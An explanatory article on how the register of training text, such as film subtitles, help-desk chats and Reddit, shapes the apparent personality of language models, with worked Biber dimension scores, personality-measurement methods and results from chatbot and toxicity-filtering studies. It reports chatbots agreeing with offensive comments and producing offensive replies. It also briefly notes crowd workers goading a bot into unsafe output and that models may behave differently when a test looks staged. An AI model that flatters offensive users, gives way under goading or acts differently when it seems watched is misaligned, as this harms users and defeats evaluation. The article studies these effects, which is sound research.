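# How the Register of Training Text Shapes a Language Model's Apparent Character

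## What register is and how a model's character is measured

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, most of which people wrote for a particular reader and purpose, such as winning an argument on a forum, filling an encyclopedia or reporting a fire. Users tend to describe models as they would people, calling one warm and another curt or pedantic. A model's apparent character is the set of stable traits that readers or tests attribute to it from its output. The term does not imply an inner self. Some of that character may come from the varieties of language in the training text. To find out how much, a researcher needs separate measures of the language and the character.

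### Register, genre and style

Linguists call a variety of language that belongs to a situation of use a register. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) lists purpose, audience, mode (speech or writing) and the circumstances of production among the factors that define a situation. Each situation makes certain grammatical features useful, so people use them often, and the frequencies of these features make the register recognisable.

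Suppose someone asks why their bread goes stale so fast. A reply on a forum might run:

> I think it's the fridge. Bread goes hard way faster in the cold, so I don't know why people say you should keep it there. I just leave it on the counter, and if you can't finish it in a few days, you can slice it and freeze it, and you won't notice the difference.

An encyclopedia entry might deal with the same question like this:

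> Bread becomes stale as its starch slowly recrystallizes and water moves from the crumb into the crust. This happens fastest at refrigerator temperature, so bread that must last more than a few days keeps best in a freezer.

Both texts are invented examples, each fifty words long, and they give the same information about the fridge and the freezer. The forum writer is typing quickly to one person, so they use pronouns, contractions and verbs of opinion. The encyclopedia writer has time to revise and no particular reader in mind, so they use more nouns and don't address anyone as "you".

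In the textbook *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad distinguish register from genre and style. They use "genre" for the conventions that organise a whole text, such as the greeting that opens a letter. A genre marker may occur only once, whereas register features recur throughout the text. "Style" covers habits that the situation does not require. For example, another editor could write the bread entry in very short sentences, and it would still be an encyclopedia entry. Machine-learning papers often use "genre" where a linguist would say "register", and "style" for any manner of writing, including a tone that a user requests.

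### Counting grammar

Biber published the standard method for measuring register in 1988, in *Variation across Speech and Writing*, using a collection of texts from 23 registers.

The method starts by counting 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text. They include past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, contractions, nouns, and "private" verbs, which name mental acts such as thinking or knowing. Longer texts tend to contain more of each feature, so the analyst converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words. Two features, average word length and vocabulary variety, have their own scales.

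The rates then need a common footing, because nouns are many times more frequent than private verbs and would otherwise swamp them. Standardising provides it. If a feature has rate x in one text, and mean m and standard deviation s over the whole collection, its standardised value is

z = (x − m) / s.

A value of +1 means that the text lies one standard deviation above the average for that feature.

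Factor analysis next uses the correlations between features to find groups that rise and fall together. According to its documentation, pybiber's *Biber analyzer*, a free program for this work, discards any feature that has no correlation above 0.2 with another, then extracts a chosen number of factors and rotates them to make them easier to interpret. Each feature then has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are associated. Analysts usually disregard loadings between −0.35 and 0.35. A factor often has both positive and negative loadings, and where the features with positive loadings are common, those with negative loadings are scarce.

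Biber then identified the function that the features in each group share and named the factor after it. A factor interpreted this way is called a "dimension". The names are a linguist's interpretation of statistical groupings.

The first of Biber's six dimensions runs from involved language, which is personal and interactive, to informational language, which is dense and heavy with nouns. The second separates narrative from other writing, chiefly by past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. The third contrasts relative clauses that spell out what a noun refers to with words like "here" and "later", which make sense only to someone who knows the situation. The fourth is overt persuasion, marked by infinitives and verbs such as "will" and "must". The fifth is abstract information, marked by passives and connecting words like "however". The sixth, which Biber called on-line informational elaboration,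 measures "that" clauses and other signs of a speaker packing in information in real time.

To place a text on a dimension, the analyst adds the standardised values of the dimension's positive features and subtracts those of its negative ones. The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* gives this rule, and Nieth and colleagues describe a version that also weights each feature. The two bread texts can serve as a small example, using four positive features from the first dimension and one negative feature, nouns. The means and standard deviations are the ones Biber published for his whole collection.

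| Feature | Biber's mean (s.d.) | Forum: count, rate | Forum: z | Encyclopedia: count, rate | Encyclopedia: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | 18.0 (10.4) | 3, 60 | 4.04 | 0, 0 | −1.73 |
| Contractions | 13.5 (18.6) | 4, 80 | 3.58 | 0, 0 | −0.73 |
| Second-person pronouns | 9.9 (13.8) | 3, 60 | 3.63 | 0, 0 | −0.72 |
| First-person pronouns | 27.2 (26.1) | 3, 60 | 1.26 | 0, 0 | −1.04 |
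| Nouns (subtracted) | 180.5 (35.6) | 6, 120 | −1.70 | 12, 240 | 1.67 |

For the forum reply, the four positive values sum to 12.51, and subtracting −1.70 brings the score to about 14.2. For the encyclopedia entry, the sum is −4.22, and subtracting 1.67 gives about −5.9. As expected, the reply is well towards the involved end and the entry is towards the informational end.

The size of the gap is not very reliable, because in a text of fifty words, one more "you" raises the rate by 20 per thousand and the score by almost 1.5. Nieth and colleagues treat the features as stable only from about 400 tokens. They also list 28 features for the full first dimension, so the scores in this example are not comparable with published ones. On Biber's scale, face-to-face conversations average about 35 and official documents about −18.

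A dimension score also leaves out much that matters for character, such as rudeness, which has to be measured another way. "I think you're a genius" and "I think you're an idiot" have the same pronouns, contraction and private verb, and the same number of nouns, so they score as equally involved on the first dimension.

### Where the text enters

A model meets text at several stages of training, and the same forum reply would do different work at each of them.

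Pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The model reads a text token by token and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to reduce the total of

−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

The total is small when the model gave high probability to what the writer wrote. The formula does not favour courtesy or truth, so if a document opens with a forum quarrel, a good prediction is more quarrel. The seven open models that Nieth and colleagues compared were pretrained on between 12 and 36 trillion tokens. Developers take most of this text from the public web, and its mixture of registers depends on how they collect and filter it. They can now inspect that mixture with software that labels web pages by register. Some developers, including the makers of the Qwen models, have also added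 text generated by other models. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant.

Continued pretraining applies the same objective to a new body of text, usually a much smaller one from a single field or source, such as an entire archive of forum threads. Because the objective is still to predict the text, the model's predictions shift towards the register of the new text without any instruction to do so.

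In instruction tuning, each training example pairs a request with a good answer, and the model learns to predict the answer. These datasets are small compared with the pretraining text. Apertus, an open model, had about 4 million examples, and Llama 3.3 had more than 10 million. But the model learns from them which of the many voices in its pretraining text to use when replying to a user, and that voice comes from the people or models that wrote the answers. Pairing the bread question with the forum reply, for example, would train the model to answer users in the register of that reply.

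Preference optimisation is the last of the usual training stages. Raters, either people or other models, compare two or more answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. A register can therefore become more common merely because raters like it. If they prefer long, orderly answers, the model will tend to produce more of them, whether or not anyone intended to teach that style.

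Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset, and it can take any of these forms. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model at the time of use. It can ask for a register or a role without changing the model's weights. A change in apparent character may therefore be temporary, and a researcher has to keep the prompt constant to attribute a change to the training text.

### Three ways to measure apparent character

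Psychologists commonly describe human personality by the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). This scheme is also based largely on factor analysis, applied to the words people use to describe themselves and others. Researchers have used it to study language models, along with simpler scales such as toxicity, which covers rude, disrespectful or hateful language.

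The most direct approach is to give the model a personality questionnaire. The tester presents statements such as "I am talkative", asks for a rating from one to five, and averages the ratings for each trait. This takes little effort and produces scores in a form psychologists know. But a model can rate itself as patient and then write impatient replies. A person can answer from memories of their own conduct, while a model in a fresh conversation usually has no record of its other conversations. Its training text may well contain the questionnaire and its scoring key. Its rating is also a predicted token, which can change with the wording of the statement or the order of the options.

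Classifiers let researchers study a model's character without asking the model to describe itself. A classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a text. A toxicity classifier, for example, typically learns from comments that people have marked as offensive or harmless. The researcher runs the classifier over a model's answers and compares the average scores. A more flexible method uses a second language model as the judge, with written instructions about what to score. Both methods score only the text, so the researcher still has to infer character from it. A classifier may also score register as if it were a trait, for example by marking friendly swearing as hostile.

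Nieth and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell human from machine writing using only the 67 features. One classifier for all five of their registers was right 88 per cent of the time, while classifiers for single registers were right 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The same grammatical evidence evidently means different things in different registers. Their classifiers did not judge personality, but there is no obvious reason why judgements of personality should be any different.

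A behavioural test sets up a situation and records what the model does. The tester might confidently state a falsehood and see whether the model corrects it, or ask for help with something harmful and see whether it refuses. These tests come closest to measuring what most people care about, but each one is narrow. A model that corrects errors about bread may defer to a user about medicine. A model may also respond differently when the situation looks staged. A failure doesn't always reveal character, since a model that doesn't correct a falsehood may be eager to please or may not know the answer.

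These methods can give different results for the same model even when each works correctly. A model could describe itself as agreeable, write brusquely and still correct every error a user makes.

### Trait scores move with style and role

An experiment can settle how far a trait score depends on the manner of writing, at least for prompts. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) independently varied the personality, role and style specified in a prompt. The personality was either a high level of one Big Five trait or left unspecified. The role was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. The style was emotional, rational or unspecified. For each of the 54 combinations, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, held 20 ten-turn conversations with a second agent in English and 20 in Japanese, for a total of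 1,080 in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then rated how strongly the first agent expressed each trait on a scale from one to five.

In the chat conversations, style changed the model's apparent personality even when the prompt named no trait. Asking for emotional expression raised the agreeableness score and lowered conscientiousness and emotional stability. Asking for rational expression raised conscientiousness and lowered extraversion and openness. The model's role also had an effect, as it came across as more conscientious and less open when buying or selling in the shop than in idle chat.

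Nagao and colleagues compared the three influences using omega squared, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that one factor accounts for. The shares for the English conversations, excluding the effects of particular combinations of factors, were as follows.

| Trait scored | Trait in the prompt | Role | Expressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
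| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

For conscientiousness, the style instruction accounted for about six times as much variation as an explicit instruction to be conscientious. For neuroticism, the explicit instruction had more effect than style. When the prompt asked for neuroticism, the model displayed it almost regardless of anything else, and in the chat conversations it scored the maximum in every style.

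The share of variation that a trait instruction explains depends on what else varies. The openness instruction accounted for 0.73 of the variation in conversations where only style varied alongside it, and for 0.25 where only role did. The effect of style also depended on role, since an emotional style lowered the score of a chat partner instructed to be conscientious but not that of a salesperson given the same instruction.

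There are reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The judge was a model, and Nagao and colleagues did not check its scores against human raters. When a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rescored the English conversations, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, one of the two traits that style affected most. The styles and traits also overlap in meaning, so a judge that associates conscientiousness with being measured and methodical will rate a rational tone as conscientious almost by definition. Every conversation came from one model, so the statistics describe variation among its outputs and do not show that other models behave the same way.

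Even so, the weights of GPT-5.2 were the same throughout. If the same weights can look diligent or anxious depending on the style and role in the prompt, a trait score from a single setting is not a fixed property of the model. Training data that changes the model's style could also change the score, and the new score would not show whether anything else about the model had changed.

### A way of speaking or a kind of speaker

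Suppose developers train a model on a large archive of forum replies, and it then sounds blunter and more casual. One explanation is that the model has copied a way of speaking. It uses more contractions and second-person pronouns, and readers draw their usual conclusions about anyone who talks like that, but its advice has not changed. Another explanation is that the model has inferred what kind of person writes this way. Forum grammar tends to occur alongside other behaviors of forum users, such as guessing, teasing or refusing to back down. A model that treats the grammar as a sign of the person can predict those behaviors better, and so may begin to show them. This second explanation is close to the persona selection model, the hypothesis that training selects among characters a model learned to write as during pretraining.

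Next-token prediction gives a reason to expect that a model learns both to infer who is writing and to rely on local word patterns. Inferring that the writer is a teenager or a tax lawyer helps the model predict the next sentence, but much of that sentence is predictable from the last few words alone.

Research on human writing gives the first account some support. In *Linguistic variation across texts*, Gracheva (2023) measured how much register and writers' characteristics contributed to functional linguistic variation. Register made a major contribution, while social and individual characteristics did not help explain the variation. Grammar of this sort seems to carry much more information about the situation than about the writer. A reader who infers a personality from a model's pronouns and contractions may therefore be mistaking signs of a situation for signs of a personality. However,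 the opinions, insults and mistakes in forum text also give clues about its writers, and a model could learn from those.

The two accounts predict different behaviour outside the register of the training text. If the model only copied a manner, asking it for a formal report should restore its old character along with its old grammar, and behavioural tests should give the same results as before. If it inferred a speaker, some of the forum user's character should persist in the formal report, perhaps as a readiness to guess, even if the report contains no contractions.

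## Chatbots trained on film subtitles, help-desk logs and Reddit

Around 2015, researchers began training neural networks to hold conversations using large collections of human dialogue instead of hand-written rules. Most of these systems learned from one main source, and none had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They conversed poorly by present standards, but they show fairly clearly how a single register shapes a model's voice.

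### A help-desk worker and a woman called Julia

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained two recurrent networks to reply to messages. Each network reads a message one token at a time, compresses it into a list of numbers, and then writes a reply one token at a time. They trained one network on 30 million tokens of chats between customers and an IT help desk, and a larger one on 923 million tokens of film subtitles.

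To measure how well each model predicted unseen text, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(next token)).

The help-desk model reached a perplexity of 8 and the subtitle model 17. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the subtitle model had a vocabulary five times as large, but the help-desk model's lower perplexity is unsurprising, since help-desk chats are more routine than film dialogue.

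The help-desk model learned the routine of a support chat, opening with "what can i help you with today", moving on to questions about error messages and operating systems, and closing with "have a nice night". It also reproduced lines that made sense only for the employees who had first typed them. One chat included an offer to "take a remote of your machine" and later the line "its done", although the model had no means of connecting to anything. In the same chat, after the user had answered Linux, the model produced the question "is it windows xp or windows 7".

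The subtitle model's replies described a woman named Julia, born on July 20th, 1977, who lived "out in the boonies". Its replies to repeated questions about morality, such as "i don't have ethics", "you're not a cop" and "be a man!", sounded like a different film character. Its answers about work were also inconsistent, with the model a lawyer when Vinyals and Le asked what its job was and a doctor when they asked what it did.

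The help-desk model seems the steadier character, probably because its training text came from one situation. Many employees wrote the replies, but they were all doing the same job, so a mixture of their replies still sounds like a help-desk worker. The logs also marked which side of the chat was speaking. However, the published samples are few, and their questions suited the model and didn't include personal ones such as where it was born.

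### Lines without speakers

The subtitles came from OpenSubtitles, a free collection that researchers used widely for this purpose. Its files contain a film's dialogue but not the speakers' names. Vinyals and Le therefore treated each line as a reply to the one before it, even though one character often speaks several lines in a row. Their model learned from pairs of lines, so its training did not reward it for giving a consistent life story over a whole conversation.

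Without names, the model can learn only what characters in general say next. Its prediction is a weighted average over everyone who might be speaking:

p(reply | question) = Σ p(speaker | question) × p(reply | question, speaker).

Suppose that, across all films, the most likely answer to "What is your job?" is "I'm a lawyer", at 3 per cent, followed by "I'm a doctor" at 2.9 per cent. For "What do you do?", the order might be reversed. A program that always picks the most likely answer would then give a different profession for each question, even though the probabilities barely change between them. These percentages are invented, but they show how a model's answers can each sound like a person's without consistently describing the same person.

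*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) called such output a consensus response of the people in the training data. It reported the same fault in a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation, which gave its location as Los Angeles, Madrid and England in answer to three similar questions. The fault therefore arises wherever a model is trained on many speakers without labels showing who is speaking, not only when the text comes from film.

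Averaging also makes a model dull. Almost any character might say "I don't know", so that reply gets a little probability from all of them, while an informative answer gets it from only a few. Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, tried to correct this in a subtitle model by favouring words related to the user's message. In response to a line in which Han Solo introduces himself as captain and asks who is in charge, a standard remedy for dullness produced "i don't know sir sir", while their method produced "i am captain kirk commander of the ship". The second reply is livelier, but its character was still prompted by the input line.

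Even a script that named every speaker would not teach a model to talk exactly as people do. In *Television Dialogue* (2009), Paulo Quaglio compared the sitcom *Friends* with recordings of American conversation. The two were close on Biber's first dimension, since both are full of pronouns, contractions and private verbs. But real speakers were vaguer, with more phrases like "kind of" and "or something", and told more stories, while the sitcom characters used more emotional and emphatic language. Natalia Levshina's *Online Film Subtitles as a Corpus* (2017) reports that film subtitles also resemble informal conversation but are more emotional and less spontaneous.

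These differences suit a script, which has to hold an audience's attention and leaves no time for rambling. One would expect a model trained on subtitles to sound chatty but also abrupt and dramatic, as Julia does about morality. A few selected replies are not enough to confirm this, and Vinyals and Le did not measure the grammar of their model's output.

### A vector for each speaker

Li and colleagues tried to give such a model a consistent persona. They started with the same kind of network, in which an encoder turns the incoming message into a list of numbers and a decoder uses that list to write the reply. At each step, the decoder updates its internal state from its previous state and the latest word, then predicts the next word.

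To this they added a vector, another list of numbers, for every speaker in the training data. The vector enters the decoder at every step:

h(t) = LSTM(h(t−1), e(t), v(i)).

Here h(t) is the decoder's state at step t, e(t) is the vector for the current word, v(i) is the vector for speaker i, and LSTM is the type of recurrent unit that combines them. The speaker's vector is an input at every step, so it can influence every word of the reply.

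When the model predicts a word badly, training adjusts the vector of the person who wrote that word, along with the rest of the network. Each person has one vector for all their conversations, so it gradually comes to encode whatever helps to predict what they write, such as dialect, age or home country. People who reply alike end up with similar vectors, so if one British-sounding speaker has said that they live in the UK, the model can give the same answer for another who never mentioned it. To use the trained model, a researcher picks a speaker, and the decoder writes with that speaker's vector. In recent research, "persona vectors" means something different, namely directions that researchers find inside a model after training.

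Li and colleagues trained this model on the conversations of 74,003 Twitter users. They also trained a model on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, which name the speakers. The scripts had only 13 main characters and 69,565 turns, too little to teach a network to converse, so they first trained it on OpenSubtitles. On the scripts, they also tested a version that combines the vectors of the speaker and the person addressed, reasoning that Ross in *Friends* talks differently to his sister than to Rachel.

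The replies were scored by perplexity and by BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the one a person wrote. BLEU scores are always low in open conversation because there are many good replies and the test usually contains only one.

| Data and measure | No speaker vector | Speaker vector | Speaker and addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | not tested |
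| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92% | 1.12% | not tested |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Television, BLEU | 1.60% | 1.82% | 1.83% |

On Twitter, perplexity fell by about 11 per cent and BLEU rose by about 22 per cent. When Li and colleagues also re-ranked the candidate replies to penalise generic ones, the vector raised BLEU from 1.41 to 1.66 per cent, a gain of about 18 per cent. Adding the addressee made almost no difference, perhaps because there were so few scripts.

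The gain looks larger in perplexity than in the training objective, the average of −log p, which fell from 3.85 to 3.74, or about 3 per cent. Once the model had been given the message and had learned the habits of Twitter, information about who was writing improved its predictions of their words only a little. This is consistent with Gracheva's finding that register matters far more than the individual writer, although a better network might have got more out of the same vectors.

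To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions that should have matching answers, such as the country and the city where someone lives. They collected answers for 20 speakers per pair, and five judges compared each set with answers from the model without vectors. Excluding ties, the judges found the speaker model at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7 per cent of cases. They rated it clearly more consistent in 6.1 per cent, and the other model clearly more consistent in 1.6 per cent. One sampled speaker was from England, lived in London and was 18 however the question was put. Another said they lived in Indonesia but, when asked where they were from, said England. Li and colleagues described the gains as not spectacular.

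Later systems could take a character from a written description instead. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, short biographies of film characters and had it write their dialogue. A second model then picked the speaker's biography from three similar ones. On genuine film dialogue, it was right 82 per cent of the time when given both the other character's biography and their lines, and 58 per cent when given neither, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. So a character's own lines identify them to some extent, but much of the identifying information comes from whom they are talking to. Without extra training on film dialogue, Llama often copied details from the biography into its lines, which made the speaker easy to identify but did not make the voice any more like theirs.

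### What came with Reddit

Reddit, a site of thousands of topical forums, offered far more conversation than scripts did, and it recorded who was replying to what. It also had a different tone. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran automatic classifiers on four collections used to train chatbots. The sentiment score runs from −1 for negative to 1 for positive, and a higher readability score means harder text.

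| Collection | Sentiment | Readability | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu technical support | 0.29 | 6.1 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Reddit politics | −0.18 | 6.3 | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Twitter | 0.40 | 3.2 | 0.63% | 3.63% |

Technical support conversations had about one thirty-fifth as much offensive language as political discussion on Reddit, although the two were about equally hard to read. The figures depend on classifiers that sometimes made errors because of register. One flagged "killing a process", an ordinary phrase in computing, and Henderson and colleagues had to correct for it. The comparison also uses politics, which is one of the more hostile parts of Reddit.

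They then trained two models on the Twitter collection and compared two ways of choosing words. When the program searched for the most likely reply as a whole, classifiers marked 0.21 per cent of one model's replies and 0.48 per cent of the other's as offensive. When it drew words at random in proportion to their probability, the figures rose to 4.06 and 3.60 per cent, close to the 3.63 per cent in the tweets themselves. Both models had learned the rudeness of Twitter, but searching for the most likely reply mostly avoided it. A model's apparent politeness can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to its training text.

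Microsoft's DialoGPT was a much larger attempt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built it on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and trained it on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017, about 1.8 billion words. They left out forums known for offensive content, replies containing blocklisted phrases, and the blandest replies. The model sounded like a casual forum user. Asked for the boiling point of water, it answered "I think it's about 212 F." Asked whether money buys happiness, it replied "Depends how much money you spend on it."

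Crowd workers compared DialoGPT's replies with real ones from Reddit and judged which seemed more likely to come from a person. They chose the human reply 50 per cent of the time and the standard DialoGPT reply 45 per cent. But when a version of the model re-ranked its replies to avoid generic ones, they chose its reply 50 per cent of the time and the human one 46 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggested that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on memes that the judges did not know. One judge objected that "I was today years old when I realized this", a common joke on the site, did not seem human-like. Training tends to average out such oddities, so a model trained on a forum may sound more human to an outsider than the forum's members do.

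The filtering removed swearing much more thoroughly than hostility. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive. They had DialoGPT and GPT-3, a later OpenAI model with broader training, each reply to every thread. Crowd workers labelled the replies and the original comments, marking 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies and 389 of GPT-3's as offensive. Only 3 per cent of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40 per cent of GPT-3's and 66 per cent of Reddit users' offensive comments.

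The human replies agreed with 42 per cent of offensive comments but only 13 per cent of inoffensive ones. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were each almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Baheti and colleagues suspect that most people who dislike an offensive comment don't answer it. If so, the replies the models learned from would overstate how many readers approve. The labels for agreement were fairly noisy, but a separate automatic analysis of five million threads found the same tendency among human users.

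A model that copied only the contractions and pronouns of forum talk would not be expected to agree with insults more often than with other comments. DialoGPT's tendency to do so suggests that it learned more than grammar. But it need not have inferred a kind of person, since it could have learned directly that agreement tends to follow insults.

### What polite conversation changed

Facebook's BlenderBot allows a cleaner comparison because researchers tested the same model before and after a change of register. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), Roller, Dinan and colleagues first trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on four small sets of conversations by crowd workers, who were told not to use offensive language.

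In ConvAI2, with 140,000 utterances, two strangers got to know each other while playing people described in a few sentences. In Empathetic Dialogues, with 50,000, one person described an emotional situation and the other listened sympathetically. In Wizard of Wikipedia, with 194,000, people discussed a topic while one of them consulted Wikipedia. Blended Skill Talk, with 76,000, mixed all three kinds of conversation. Together the sets held about 460,000 utterances, or one for every 3,300 Reddit comments.

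Roller and colleagues measured the effect on offensiveness in a version of the model that has 90 million parameters. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) repeats the measurement on the version with 2.7 billion. In both cases, a classifier checked replies to Reddit threads and to the friendly chats of ConvAI2. The table gives the percentage of replies it flagged as unsafe.

| Source of replies | 90M test: Reddit | 90M test: friendly chat | 2.7B test: Reddit | 2.7B test: friendly chat |
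|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5 | 3.8 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| Model trained on Reddit only | 17.8 | 12.1 | 19.3 | 8.1 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 9.5 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 1.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was about as offensive as Reddit users when it replied to Reddit threads. It carried some of that manner into friendly chats, where it was offensive two or three times as often as people were. Fine-tuning cut the rate of offensive replies by about half on Reddit threads and by more than three quarters in friendly chats. But the fine-tuned model was still more than five times as likely to be flagged as offensive on a Reddit thread as in a friendly chat, so a quarrel in the prompt could bring back the forum's manner.

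*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* describes a test on 180 conversations in which crowd workers had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Human judges accepted 57.2 per cent of the replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on Reddit, and 55.0 per cent after it was fine-tuned on polite conversations. The fine-tuning had changed how the model usually talked, but had not made it better at handling hostile people. The crowd workers who wrote those polite conversations had presumably met very little hostility while doing so.

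BlenderBot closely copied the pleasant small talk between strangers in its training conversations. In 100 conversations it used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human utterances, and "have any hobbies" 34 times, compared with none. If a user mentioned a dog, it tended to say it had a dog too and loved walking it. It also changed the subject before a conversation went deep, which Roller and colleagues thought might be a side effect of ConvAI2. These habits make sense when two people have just met and have a few minutes to talk, but they are odd as a chatbot's permanent character.

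BlenderBot's friendliness sometimes extended to agreeing with offensive comments. Baheti and colleagues gave it 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. Human judges found 13.6 per cent of its replies offensive, compared with 26.0 per cent of DialoGPT's, but BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment more often, in 26.0 per cent of cases against DialoGPT's 21.2 per cent. It often did so by opening with "I know right?" BlenderBot also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT, at 14.4 per cent against 7.2, so it did not simply agree with everything. The two systems differ in size and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

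Roller and colleagues asked judges whether they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot or with Meena, a Google chatbot of similar size. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot won 53 per cent of the comparisons when trained on Reddit alone and 75 per cent after fine-tuning. But the 75 per cent depended on a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens long, and without that rule the fine-tuned model won only 50 per cent. Some of what judges took for interest in the conversation therefore came from the rule rather than from the empathetic dialogues.

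### Modern assistants among Reddit users

Assistants now go through far more fine-tuning than BlenderBot did, and Reddit is only one of many sources in their pretraining text. In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) compared human Reddit users with six assistants from 2024 and 2025, most of which newer models have since replaced. They took open-ended questions from 175 Reddit communities on subjects such as health, parenting and technology, and gathered about 11,700 human replies. They then gave each model some of these questions and told it to "behave like several social media users" and write comments of 100 to 300 words.

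A classifier trained on Reddit text then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each comment was to show a high level of each Big Five trait. These are the averages with the models set to their least random output.

| Author | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.491 | 0.425 | 0.309 | 0.512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 0.440 | 0.330 | 0.518 |
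| GPT-4.1 | 0.485 | 0.444 | 0.354 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.481 | 0.453 | 0.376 | 0.483 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.486 | 0.472 | 0.400 | 0.476 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.493 | 0.474 | 0.395 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.491 | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.450 |

All six models scored higher than the Reddit users on agreeableness. The gap was 0.3 human standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 for Llama 3.3. Five of the six scored lower on neuroticism, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored very slightly higher. Extraversion hardly differed, and openness was somewhat higher in the models. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich also scored conscientiousness but declined to interpret it, because it is hard to detect in a short text. More randomness in the models' output changed the scores almost not at all.

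The scores come from classifiers, which may not distinguish a manner of writing from a personality trait. Several of the models' comments opened with sympathetic phrases such as "Hey, I totally get where you're coming from!", which could raise an agreeableness score whatever followed. The human sample is also biased, because Reddit users answer the questions they care about, while the models had to answer whatever they were given.

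The prompt asked for social media comments, so the results do not show how much these assistants sound like Reddit in ordinary use, but they do show that the assistants can still write in that voice. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a post about memory loss with "Holy shit, yes!", and Llama 3.3 told the same poster that it had had memory trouble since a car accident. This past was fictional, like Julia's.

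Yet even when told to write as forum users, the models were more agreeable than the real users. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich attribute this to training that rewards cooperation. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so they could not compare a model before and after such training. If they are right, a modern assistant can adopt the forum's casual style at a user's request while remaining largely agreeable. By contrast, BlenderBot, which was trained on a few hundred thousand polite utterances, moved back towards the forum users' less agreeable manner when it answered a forum thread.

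## Toxic forum text in pretraining data

Roller and colleagues pretrained BlenderBot on Reddit text and then fine-tuned it on polite conversation. Other developers have tried to keep rude text out of pretraining. In an early example, Google researchers building C4, a large collection of web pages, discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, even when the page used the word harmlessly.

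Later filters mostly used classifiers. Researchers have relied heavily on Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It counts rude language as toxic if it is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a reader would call the text toxic. A text that scores 0.9 is more likely to be called toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it isn't necessarily ruder.

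### Removing toxic documents

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a toxicity threshold. They sampled short texts from each model in sets of 25, both without a prompt and as continuations of 100,000 snippets of web text. The table gives the percentage of sets in which Perspective gave at least one text a toxicity score above 0.5.

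| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 16 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9 | 28 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11 | 20 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4 | 17 | 41 |

Filtering clearly worked, but it was imprecise. Only about 0.6 per cent of C4 documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, so the strictest filter removed over a hundred documents for each one that was probably toxic. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Another method did better on all three tests without changing the model. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier accepted, or the least toxic if it accepted none. This cut the rates to 1, 5 and 31 per cent.

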